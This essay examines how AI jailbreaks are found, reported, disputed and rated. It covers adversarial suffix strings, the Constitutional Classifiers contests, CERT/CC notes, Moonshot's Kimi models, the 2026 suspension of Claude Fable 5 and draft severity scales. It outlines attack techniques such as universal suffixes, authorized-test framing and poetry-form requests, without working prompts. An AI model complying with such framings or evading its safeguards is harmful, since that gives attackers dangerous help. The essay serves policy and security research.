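On 27 July 2023 Andy Zou, Matt Fredrikson and four colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, along with the code that produced their jailbreaks. Until then people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand. The researchers' program searched for a string of characters that made a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The search required access to a model's inner workings, so they ran it on openly available models, but the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. When the researchers tried several strings on each request, GPT-3.5 complied with 87.9% of requests, Google's PaLM 2 with 66%, GPT-4 with 53.6% and Anthropic's Claude 2 with 2.1%.

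Zico Kolter and his fellow researchers told the companies before publishing their paper, and warned readers that some of the examples might stop working. On 1 August 2023 Will Knight reported in Wired's *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had blocked the strings in the paper but had no defence against the method. Kolter sent Knight new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the team had thousands more.

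Most of the strings were gibberish. According to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*, developers soon found ways to block prompts that contained gibberish. That October, a team at the University of Maryland released AutoDAN, a program that wrote jailbreaks in readable language, which made them harder to detect.

None of the companies called the attack theoretical, and they acted within days, but they repaired much less than a good software patch does. The blocks were closer to Sun's patch for 8lgm's mail script, although Sun could presumably have done better. Zou and colleagues defended publishing the code by arguing that the method was simple and any determined team would have found it. They also thought publication did little extra harm for the time being, which was reasonable when chatbots could tell an attacker little that a search engine couldn't.

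Fredrikson was no more optimistic in 2026, saying in The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* that guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time". He now runs Gray Swan AI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in that view.

A few weeks after the strings came out, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues applied Project Zero's ninety-day rule to a chatbot. On 11 July 2023 they had found that an odd instruction made ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, including people's contact details. This was a privacy flaw and not quite a jailbreak. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They argued that OpenAI could easily block the instruction, but that the model would still have memorized the data, which was the underlying vulnerability. A deadline can make a company block an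 instruction, but it can't produce a method for removing the vulnerability.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that uses two filters to check what a user sends to the model and what the model sends back. The company trained the filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects, and aimed them mainly at content about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

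Anthropic's main evidence was a contest in which it offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions in detail. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none succeeded. The paper's title accordingly included the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming", meaning authorized attempts to break a system.

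Those hours went into testing a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a more lenient version and tested it with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts. These succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% for the model without filters, and the filters raised the refusal rate on customers' ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. The human testing therefore covered only the prototype, and the more lenient version had been tested only against automated attacks fixed in advance.

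Anthropic put the newer version online the same day and invited the public to break it by getting answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. At first, a fault in the web page let some people advance without really jailbreaking the model. On 5 February the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The contest closed on 10 February. Three days later Anthropic reported that 339 people had taken part, spending an estimated 3,700 hours, and that four had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000 and described in general terms what had worked.

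Anthropic published a strong robustness claim, paid members of the public to attack the system, and announced ten days later that one of them had succeeded. None of the vendors in the 1990s did anything like this. The exercise did Anthropic fairly little harm, though, because the demonstration model was there to be attacked, the company chose the subject and wrote the rules, and it could still say that only one of 339 participants had found a universal jailbreak. It is also hard to say why the public succeeded where the invited testers failed, because the public faced a more lenient system and there were more of them.

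Anthropic kept the filters and used them to protect Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. That month it also raised its top reward for a universal jailbreak to $25,000. In February 2026, Xander Davies and other outside researchers published an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the method had made jailbreaks much easier to find. It noted that in April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's thousands of hours, since the institute's testers are specialists and a different company built the safeguards. But it suggests that how long a defence survives depends as much on the testers as on the defence.

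### Reports through CERT/CC

Most people who find a jailbreak have no contest to enter. In November 2024 David Kuszmar, an independent researcher, found a way to make ChatGPT give instructions it should have refused. BleepingComputer's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics* (2025) gives his account. He could not reach anyone suitable at OpenAI. The company referred him to Bugcrowd, which ran its bounty programme, but he thought the matter too sensitive for a third party. He tried the FBI and CISA without success. BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI in December, got no answer, and sent him to CERT/CC, which reached OpenAI.

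CERT/CC published a note about the jailbreak on 30 January 2025. OpenAI thanked Kuszmar and said it was always working to make its models safer. BleepingComputer retested the jailbreak and found it still worked, though with some limits. OpenAI had not denied anything, but for weeks the report had not reached anyone who could act on it. yossarian described software vendors losing reports in much the same way in 2003.

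A second note, CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), followed on 25 April and described two methods that worked on several companies' products, including Anthropic's Claude. Cullen, who wrote the note for CERT/CC, credited the first method, called Inception, to Kuszmar and the second to Jacob Liddle. A coordination centre is a good place to report a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because a finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. But publication could embarrass the industry without singling out any company, and it gave customers no reason to switch from one affected chatbot to another.

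In July 2026 Kuszmar described his jailbreaks in an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. According to AInauten News' summary of the same title (2026), he said they worked on nearly all major models, and he called for companies to slow deployment and be more open. By then he counted seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude.

On 5 December 2026 the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr published a more specific complaint, *Anthropic* (2026). It said the researcher had reported both of these to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company went public, he tried Inception again, and the same prompts still worked on Claude. He said even the most basic blocklist should have caught them, and that Anthropic had not answered his e-mails.

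This evidence is thin. The article carries the byline "newsbot" and links to the July essay, which came out months before the test. The researcher did the test himself, and he had already spent two years arguing that the companies neglected jailbreaks. If he is right, Anthropic may have marked the reports as resolved without changing much, as the old vendors did. Or it may have blocked the prompts on its 2025 models and lost the block when it replaced them, since a company retrains or rebuilds much of its defence with each new model.

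The second explanation is only slightly more innocent. Software companies routinely keep the test for an old flaw and rerun it before each release, and a company that has a jailbreak prompt on file can do the same in seconds. Although passing this test would prove very little, a failure would be informative because the finder had already told the company exactly what to check.

### Moonshot and the BBC

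In July 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Mindgard says that it began e-mailing Moonshot on 27 July and that Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked about the findings in September. On 29 September the BBC reported that Moonshot was conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). Moonshot said it welcomed outside testing, but the BBC reported no explanation from the company for the delay.

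Mindgard published what the models had done but withheld the method, much as Ranum proposed going to a newspaper instead of releasing an exploit. The publicity drew a reply from Moonshot, as Ranum had predicted such publicity would, and gave attackers nothing. But outsiders have to decide which side to believe, a drawback Schneier also saw in the dispute between Ferguson and Intel. Mindgard sells security testing, and Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* noted that Mindgard's researchers had not established whether the models' answers about weapons would work.

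A company can reply to a jailbreak report without fixing the weakness. On 9 November Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) reported on a later Moonshot model. The three work at FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful help on only 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% when the researchers added one short piece of text, the same for every request. Judged by direct requests alone, the model would have seemed among the safest available. The researchers may have used a different weakness from the one Mindgard reported, so their result doesn't show that Moonshot ignored the earlier report.

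Kimi is also an open-weight model, so users can download it and run it on their own machines. Moonshot can add filters to its own service, but not to copies that people already have. Those copies are harder to fix than SCO's software, which customers could at least patch.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Some disputes turned on whether the finder had found anything. In June 2026 a hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, and who usually publishes his jailbreaks on social media, announced that he had broken Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as explosives and hacking. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. A true jailbreak, it said, would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. (A different jailbreak, reported privately, led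 to the model's suspension that year.)

Anthropic's reply resembles Microsoft's description of flaws as theoretical, but it could well have been correct. A chatbot may say something about explosives that is in any chemistry textbook, and a screenshot doesn't show whether the answer would help anyone. With the Mac flaw of 2017, by contrast, anybody could see that an empty password had opened the machine. To settle the Fable 5 dispute, readers would have needed the full answers and an expert to assess them, but publishing the answers would be dangerous if Pliny was right.

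Companies and finders also disagree about whether a known weakness should be fixed. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the security company LayerX could get Claude to attack a computer network by describing the attack as an authorized test. LayerX had told Anthropic weeks earlier, and the loophole was still open. Closing it might stop some criminals, but it could also stop companies that use Claude to test their own networks. Or Eshed, LayerX's chief executive, expected attacks to eventually force AI companies to change their approach. Nothing in the article suggests that Anthropic doubted LayerX, so exploit code would probably not have changed the decision.

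The AI companies have proposed severity ratings to make such arguments easier to settle. Anthropic published one with its safeguards for Fable 5, saying that governments and developers needed an agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and had none. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a draft for the whole industry. It is modeled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against using the draft until then.

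The draft covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and gives each one four scores from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain is how much the jailbroken model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. A 3 means it performs about as well as a model without safeguards.
- Capability scope is how many kinds of attack the jailbreak unlocks. A 0 means a single task, and a 3 means at least two unrelated categories.
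- Ease of deployment and ease of discovery cover how likely people are to find the jailbreak and use it.

Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the final rating, which runs from low to critical. This makes sense, because a jailbreak that gives people only what they can already buy does little harm. But the rating can also improve without any repair. If a jailbreak scores 2 for capability gain in 2026 and a freely available model can do the same things by 2028, the score falls to 0 even if the company never fixes the jailbreak. A company could therefore report fewer serious jailbreaks only because other tools had improved. It also matters who does the scoring, because outsiders can't easily check it. When Microsoft and eEye disagreed in 1999 about how bad a flaw was, customers could run eEye's program, but few outsiders can estimate how much a jailbroken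 model adds to an attacker's abilities.

### A safe harbour for researchers

8lgm could test SCO's software on a machine it controlled, and SCO had no way of knowing. Someone testing a commercial AI model needs an account with the company, which can read every prompt and close the account. Trying to get harmful answers generally breaks the terms of service. Around the end of 2023, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its image generator reproduced frames from films, and banned him again when he opened new accounts.

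Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make a legal promise not to sue people who did research in good faith and followed the companies' rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. More than a hundred researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. This is easy to answer for the legal promise, since a court or company can look afterwards at what someone did with a jailbreak. It is harder to answer for the technical promise, because the company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the prompts are still arriving. The proposal suggested letting independent parties such as universities vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a real appeal. Either would help researchers with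 institutional backing more than it would help someone like Kuszmar.

Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that had worried Ferguson, to protect research on AI models. The US Copyright Office turned them down in October 2024, largely because it thought their difficulties came from the companies' control over their own services and not from the Act. So a researcher's freedom to test a commercial model still depends mostly on the terms its developer sets.

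A year later, Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. People who found flaws would use a standard report, so that a company could reproduce and judge each flaw. Companies would run disclosure programmes that covered many kinds of flaw and gave participants a safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect, since jailbreaks often work on several companies' models.

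The need for the last of these was clear again that November, when a team that included Piercosma Bisconti of the Italian company Dexai reported that requests written as poetry got past the safeguards of many models. The Spokesman-Review later put the number at 31. The team withheld the poems that worked. Bisconti told The Guardian that the team had written to all the companies before publishing and had heard back only from Anthropic, which said it was reviewing the study. With a working centre, the team would have needed to send only one report, and the centre would have known which companies to follow up with.

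A centre would hold a collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models, which hackers could steal, as they did the archive of the Zardoz security mailing list. Like CERT/CC, which already does part of the job, it would have no power to compel anyone.

### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

When OpenAI opened its bounty programme in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they were not separate bugs an engineer could fix directly, and it sent finders to a web form. Google's bounty programme for AI products, announced in October 2025, also excluded jailbreaks and asked users to report them through the feedback button in the product. Both companies paid for flaws that let an outsider steal data or take over an account, which look much more like ordinary software vulnerabilities.

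The main exceptions cover universal jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic has paid for these since August 2024, at first only to invited testers. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and it later ran similar contests for newer models. OpenAI vetted applicants and required those it accepted to sign an agreement to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential. Under those terms, a tester can't publish a jailbreak, or even say that it exists, if OpenAI fails to fix it. Software vendors' private bounties had the same weakness, although secrecy is easier to defend when the finding might help someone make a weapon.

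OpenAI's general disclosure policy was looser. It asked finders to keep a vulnerability confidential until the company gave permission to publish, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Unlike Project Zero's 90-day rule, this policy let the vendor decide when the finder could publish.

Finders who dislike these terms can post the jailbreak, as Pliny does, which gets quick attention but also makes it available to everyone. They can also keep it secret, as The Spokesman-Review reported some people do, presumably because a company that learns of a jailbreak can block it. In 2024 Mozilla started a programme called 0Din that pays for jailbreaks of many companies' models and passes them on, much as the Zero Day Initiative does for software. This saves finders from having to locate the right person at each company. But a developer that excludes jailbreaks from its own programme has promised the finder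 nothing about what it will do with the report.

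## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a privately reported jailbreak, 2026

A finder who gets no answer from an AI company can go to CERT/CC or a journalist, as Kuszmar and Mindgard did. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive told the US government about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the government barred foreigners from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers for nearly three weeks, although nobody had published the jailbreak.

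### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added filters called classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking. It set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this extra blocking a safety margin.

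Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic released the model, it said that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks were possible with every safeguard the industry used.

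Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and its main supplier of computing. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get information from Fable 5 that would be useful in cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials about it. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with identifying Jassy as the source of the warning. Amazon reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, though someone told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model.

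At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export controls, the rules on who may receive a technology. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Someone familiar with the company told Fortune that it had 90 minutes to do so.

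On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (Bove, 2026), Lutnick said the intervening weeks were spent working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. When it blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

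### The dispute over severity

On the day of the order, Anthropic disputed the jailbreak's severity in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

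By 30 June Anthropic had tested this and established that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that the filters block as a safety margin, and not the model's dangerous abilities.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, gave a different account on X the weekend after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had reported a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or take the model down. "Dario refused," he wrote. He also thought that calling the jailbreak minor was inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation for caution.

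The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to act before the order. The person who spoke to Fortune said the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. IBTimes UK reports that Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, but does not say when the calls took place. If they came before the order, Anthropic had some notice of the government's concern.

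Anthropic's description of the jailbreak also changed. On 12 June the company mentioned only finding and fixing flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's filters should stop included exploit development among the high-risk uses, which the company intended to block. By that list, at least one of the answers in Amazon's report seems to involve a use Anthropic meant to block, rather than a harmless request that fell within the filters' safety margin.

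Anthropic replied, reasonably, that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Writing a proof of concept for a simple, known flaw is also ordinary work for network defenders. But Anthropic did not publish the demonstration, and its first statement would have been more useful if it had mentioned the code.

If weaker models can match the answers in Amazon's report, those answers gave attackers little, but they don't show what the same prompts would have produced on more difficult code. A jailbreak may produce a harmless answer because it is weak, or because the person testing it asked for something harmless. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic said could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

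Anthropic said that the reported technique exposed none of these abilities. Neither of its statements describes a test of the technique on harder targets, although the company may well have run one during its two weeks of work with Amazon and the government. The filters might also have caught more ambitious requests, since they check the model's answers as well as what users ask. The government had to decide on Friday evening how much danger a demonstration on simple flaws implied, without the results of Anthropic's later tests.

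### What outsiders could check

In 1997, administrators could run L0phtCrack on their own networks to check whether Microsoft or the L0pht was right about Windows passwords. Customers in 2026 had no comparable test for Fable 5, because the prompts, the code that the model had examined and Amazon's report all stayed private. Anyone could confirm that other public models find simple vulnerabilities, but not that they find the ones in the report.

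Outsiders could not test the original product either. When a vendor patches software, a researcher can usually keep an old copy and try the exploit on both versions. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on its own service and replaced the safeguards there, so after 1 July even someone who learned Amazon's method could not have tried it on the version the government had objected to.

The figure of over 99% covers only the technique in Amazon's report, which Anthropic had trained the new classifier to stop, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier resists adaptive attacks. Anthropic did not say how many cases it had tested.

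Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, tried both the old and the new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But the only account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in quoting the most favourable part.

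Better evidence came on 29 July, when FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models to find how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300, while FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had previously claimed that Fable 5's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model, and FAR.AI's test gave outsiders the first common measure for such comparisons.

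But the test examined Fable 5 after the repair, so it can't show whether the government was right to worry in June. Passing it also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist other jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that passed, to help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic had begun to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched for anyone else who had used Amazon's technique since the release. It did not report the result of such a search in either of its statements. If criminals had already been using the technique, the order would be easier to defend, and Schneier's window of exposure would have been open for at least three days.

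### Other possible reasons for the order

Some reports suggested that the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order. The Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and senior officials had clashed publicly with the company over AI regulation and the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Noqta, a technology blog relaying reporting by Axios, said that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the public release, and turned to export controls instead. This second-hand account refers to Mythos 5, which was never publicly released, so it may have confused the two models.

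The order is a better clue to the government's motive than the reports. It covered Mythos 5, whose users were trusted partners with few safeguards to get past. A flaw in Fable 5's filters was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them, unless officials were worried about the underlying model's capabilities. The order also applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily. This would make sense if the government mainly wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool from other countries. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

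Some evidence counts against the simplest political explanation, that officials were just retaliating against Anthropic. ITPro reported that Jassy had raised concerns about advanced models in general, not Anthropic specifically. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the reported technique, so the jailbreak probably at least triggered them. It is impossible to tell whether a company on better terms with the administration would have received a phone call instead of an order.

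### What changed for people who find jailbreaks

SCO hurried in 1994 only when 8lgm said it would publish. Anthropic faced much stronger pressure even though nobody published the method, because the finder's employer could get the attention of a government that could stop distribution. Anthropic fixed the problem in 18 days, although it considered it minor.

The penalty was also much larger than the 0.6% average fall in share price that Telang and Wattal had measured. For 19 days Anthropic could not offer its newest product anywhere, and it said that hundreds of millions of people had had access to it. A penalty this large gives developers a new reason to care who learns about jailbreaks of their models.

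Fable 5's customers had nothing to patch, so one of the usual reasons for publishing, that customers can protect themselves, does not apply. They mainly needed to know whether to believe Anthropic and how likely they were to lose their tools again. They could learn neither from the 12 June letter, which, according to Anthropic, did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process set out in law and based on clear technical grounds.

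After the suspension, Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards for testing, and give officials earlier access to its most capable models. It opened a reporting programme for outside researchers to report problems with Fable 5 on HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for others, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These steps addressed one of the complaints that Kuszmar and Mindgard had made. None of the commitments included a date for publishing what a finder had reported.

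Pliny the Liberator drew a different conclusion from the suspension. On 24 July he said he was withholding a universal jailbreak, partly because he feared more bans on models. This was a change for him. 8lgm and the L0pht could assume that a product would stay on sale whatever they published about it. A finder who now thinks publication could take a model away from everyone, including himself, has a reason to keep quiet even if he doesn't care about the company's reputation.

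Outsiders could not check whether Pliny's jailbreak was as broad as he said. If it was, and he did not tell the developer either, his silence protected the model's users from a ban but left the weakness open to anyone else who found it. This is one case, and he kept quiet only partly for fear of bans, so it does not show that people who find jailbreaks generally became more secretive.

### Rating a jailbreak

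In early July, Anthropic published a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks as a remedy for this sort of dispute. It said it was working on the idea with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) called the Frontier Model Forum's November draft strikingly similar to Anthropic's scale, but noted that nobody had confirmed Anthropic's involvement in the draft.

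The table sets the Forum's four scores beside Anthropic's draft, which scores the same things under slightly different names.

| What the scale measures | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak adds to existing tools | 0 ends the scoring; 4 means expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts | 0 means no improvement; 3 means about as capable as the model without safeguards |
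| How many kinds of attack it helps with | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one specific task; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds |
| How easily someone can turn it into an attack | Higher when the model does more of the work | 0 if a skilled person must steer it; 3 if a novice can run it with little effort |
| How easily attackers can find it | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it secret; highest if it is public | 0 if it takes great expense or special access; 3 if anyone can look it up |

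A score of 0 from the Forum means that the developer should handle a jailbreak through its ordinary policies, though the jailbreak may still be harmful. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that floods a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service, so the jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain unless it enables a better attack.

Under Anthropic's draft scale, Amazon's finding would score 0 for capability gain if weaker models could do everything in the report. Scoring would then stop, and the jailbreak that led to the suspension would get the lowest rating, "informational". If the same prompts could have reached abilities that only Mythos 5 had, the capability score could be as high as 4. The scale therefore clarifies the disagreement but does not settle it, because the two sides would disagree about that score. Anthropic also wrote the draft after the suspension,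 when it already had an opinion on how the case should come out.

A careful researcher would try a jailbreak on old, well-known vulnerabilities to avoid creating a new danger, but a model that finds only those shows no gain over existing tools. To get a high score under this method, the researcher may have to make the model find a serious new vulnerability or write a working attack. Advocates of full disclosure complained that vendors took nothing seriously without an exploit, and a scale that scores only what a finder has demonstrated would revive the demand for one. Anthropic's draft does leave some room for judgement, since reviewers may raise the final rating above the calculated one, but may never lower it.

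The draft is less clear about secrecy. It gives the top score for ease of discovery to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, but a 0 to one that a trusted finder keeps confidential. Amazon's technique, as Anthropic described it, was roughly to ask the model to fix the flaws in some code. Anyone might have thought of that, yet it was also confidential, so the draft supports either score. Rescorla's question about how often two people find the same flaw applies here too, but nobody has measured the answer for jailbreaks. The Forum's version, as Tom's Hardware describes it, avoids some of this ambiguity by considering the effort needed to find the technique.

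Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari's *Explained*, in Business Standard, names an independent body that would assign or check the framework's scores. Kumari describes the framework as a common method for developers and security researchers, so in principle anyone could fill in the four numbers. But assigning the highest capability score requires comparing a jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, a version that usually only the developer, its chosen partners and perhaps a government tester can access.

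The AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum already share jailbreaks with each other, including whole collections, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* (2026). Amazon, which found the Fable 5 jailbreak, joined in 2024, so both it and the company that called the jailbreak minor belong to the body that wrote the scale.

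## Whether AI developers have the old vendors' reason to understate weakness

SCO's managers put off repairs in 1994 because the delay cost the company little. The model of the vendor's choice expresses this as an inequality. A vendor repairs a flaw when

*c* < *q* × *b* × *H* + *r*,

that is, when the repair costs less than the vendor's share (*b*) of the expected harm (*q* × *H*) plus the bad publicity that a repair would avoid (*r*). An AI developer that learns of a jailbreak faces the same choice, but most of the terms have changed.

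### Who bears the harm

SCO's flaws mostly hurt its customers, who could complain or buy another company's Unix. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot to plan a break-in, the customer is the attacker. The victim usually has no dealings with the developer and may never learn which model the attacker used. So *b* is probably smaller for an AI developer than it was for SCO, at least until courts decide who pays for such harm.

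Prompt injection is closer to the old vendors' situation, because the planted instructions turn an AI assistant against the developer's own customer. This may partly explain why OpenAI and Google paid bounties for attacks that steal users' data but not for jailbreaks, though OpenAI's stated reason was that an engineer can't fix a jailbreak like an ordinary bug.

Weaknesses in AI models could also cause more harm than most software flaws, which should make developers more careful. But this only works up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a jailbreak contributed to a $500 billion disaster and the developer could pay at most $50 billion, it would cover no more than 10% of the damage, whatever a court decided.

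A repair can hurt customers who never attack anybody. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that this could get in the way of harmless users. Some software patches, such as Microsoft's LAN Manager fix, had a similar drawback, but with safeguards it is normal. The developer has to count every customer who gives up in annoyance as part of *c*.

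### Blocking a prompt or rebuilding the safeguard

The model assumed that a repair ends the danger. A block on one reported jailbreak ends only part of it. If *f* is the share of the danger that a measure removes, the developer takes the measure when

*c* < *f* × *q* × *b* × *H* + *r*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 5% chance of happening and would do $1 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear 2%. The expected harm is $50 million, and the developer's share is $1 million.

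| Measure | Cost to the developer | Share of danger removed | Harm the developer avoids | Harm everyone avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported prompt | $0.02 million | 5% | $0.05 million | $2.5 million |
| Rebuild the safeguard | $10 million | 60% | $0.6 million | $30 million |

The developer blocks the prompt and leaves the safeguard as it is, although the public would gain $30 million from a $10 million rebuild.

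Publishing the prompt does little to change this. Once the developer has blocked it, a journalist who tries it will find that it fails, so the developer avoids most of the embarrassment without rebuilding anything. The companies did roughly this with the adversarial strings published in July 2023, when nobody knew of a better repair.

Publicity about a general measurement gives developers a different incentive. If a bad place in a public ranking would cost a developer $12 million in sales, and only a rebuild would improve its place, the rebuild is worth $12.6 million to the developer, which goes ahead with it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attempts such a ranking. The cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the four models FAR.AI tested, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A company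 near the top can advertise a figure like that, which nobody could do with a list of blocked prompts.

### Publicity and rediscovery

*r* is hard to estimate for an AI developer. Government testers have found jailbreaks in every system they examined, so customers learn little from news of another one about whether a rival would be safer. At the other extreme, a government penalty kept Anthropic from offering Fable 5 to anyone for 19 days, and the government imposed it before the company had repaired the flaw. The prospect of such a penalty gives a developer a strong reason to build better safeguards before a release and, after the release, a reason to keep officials from hearing about failures.

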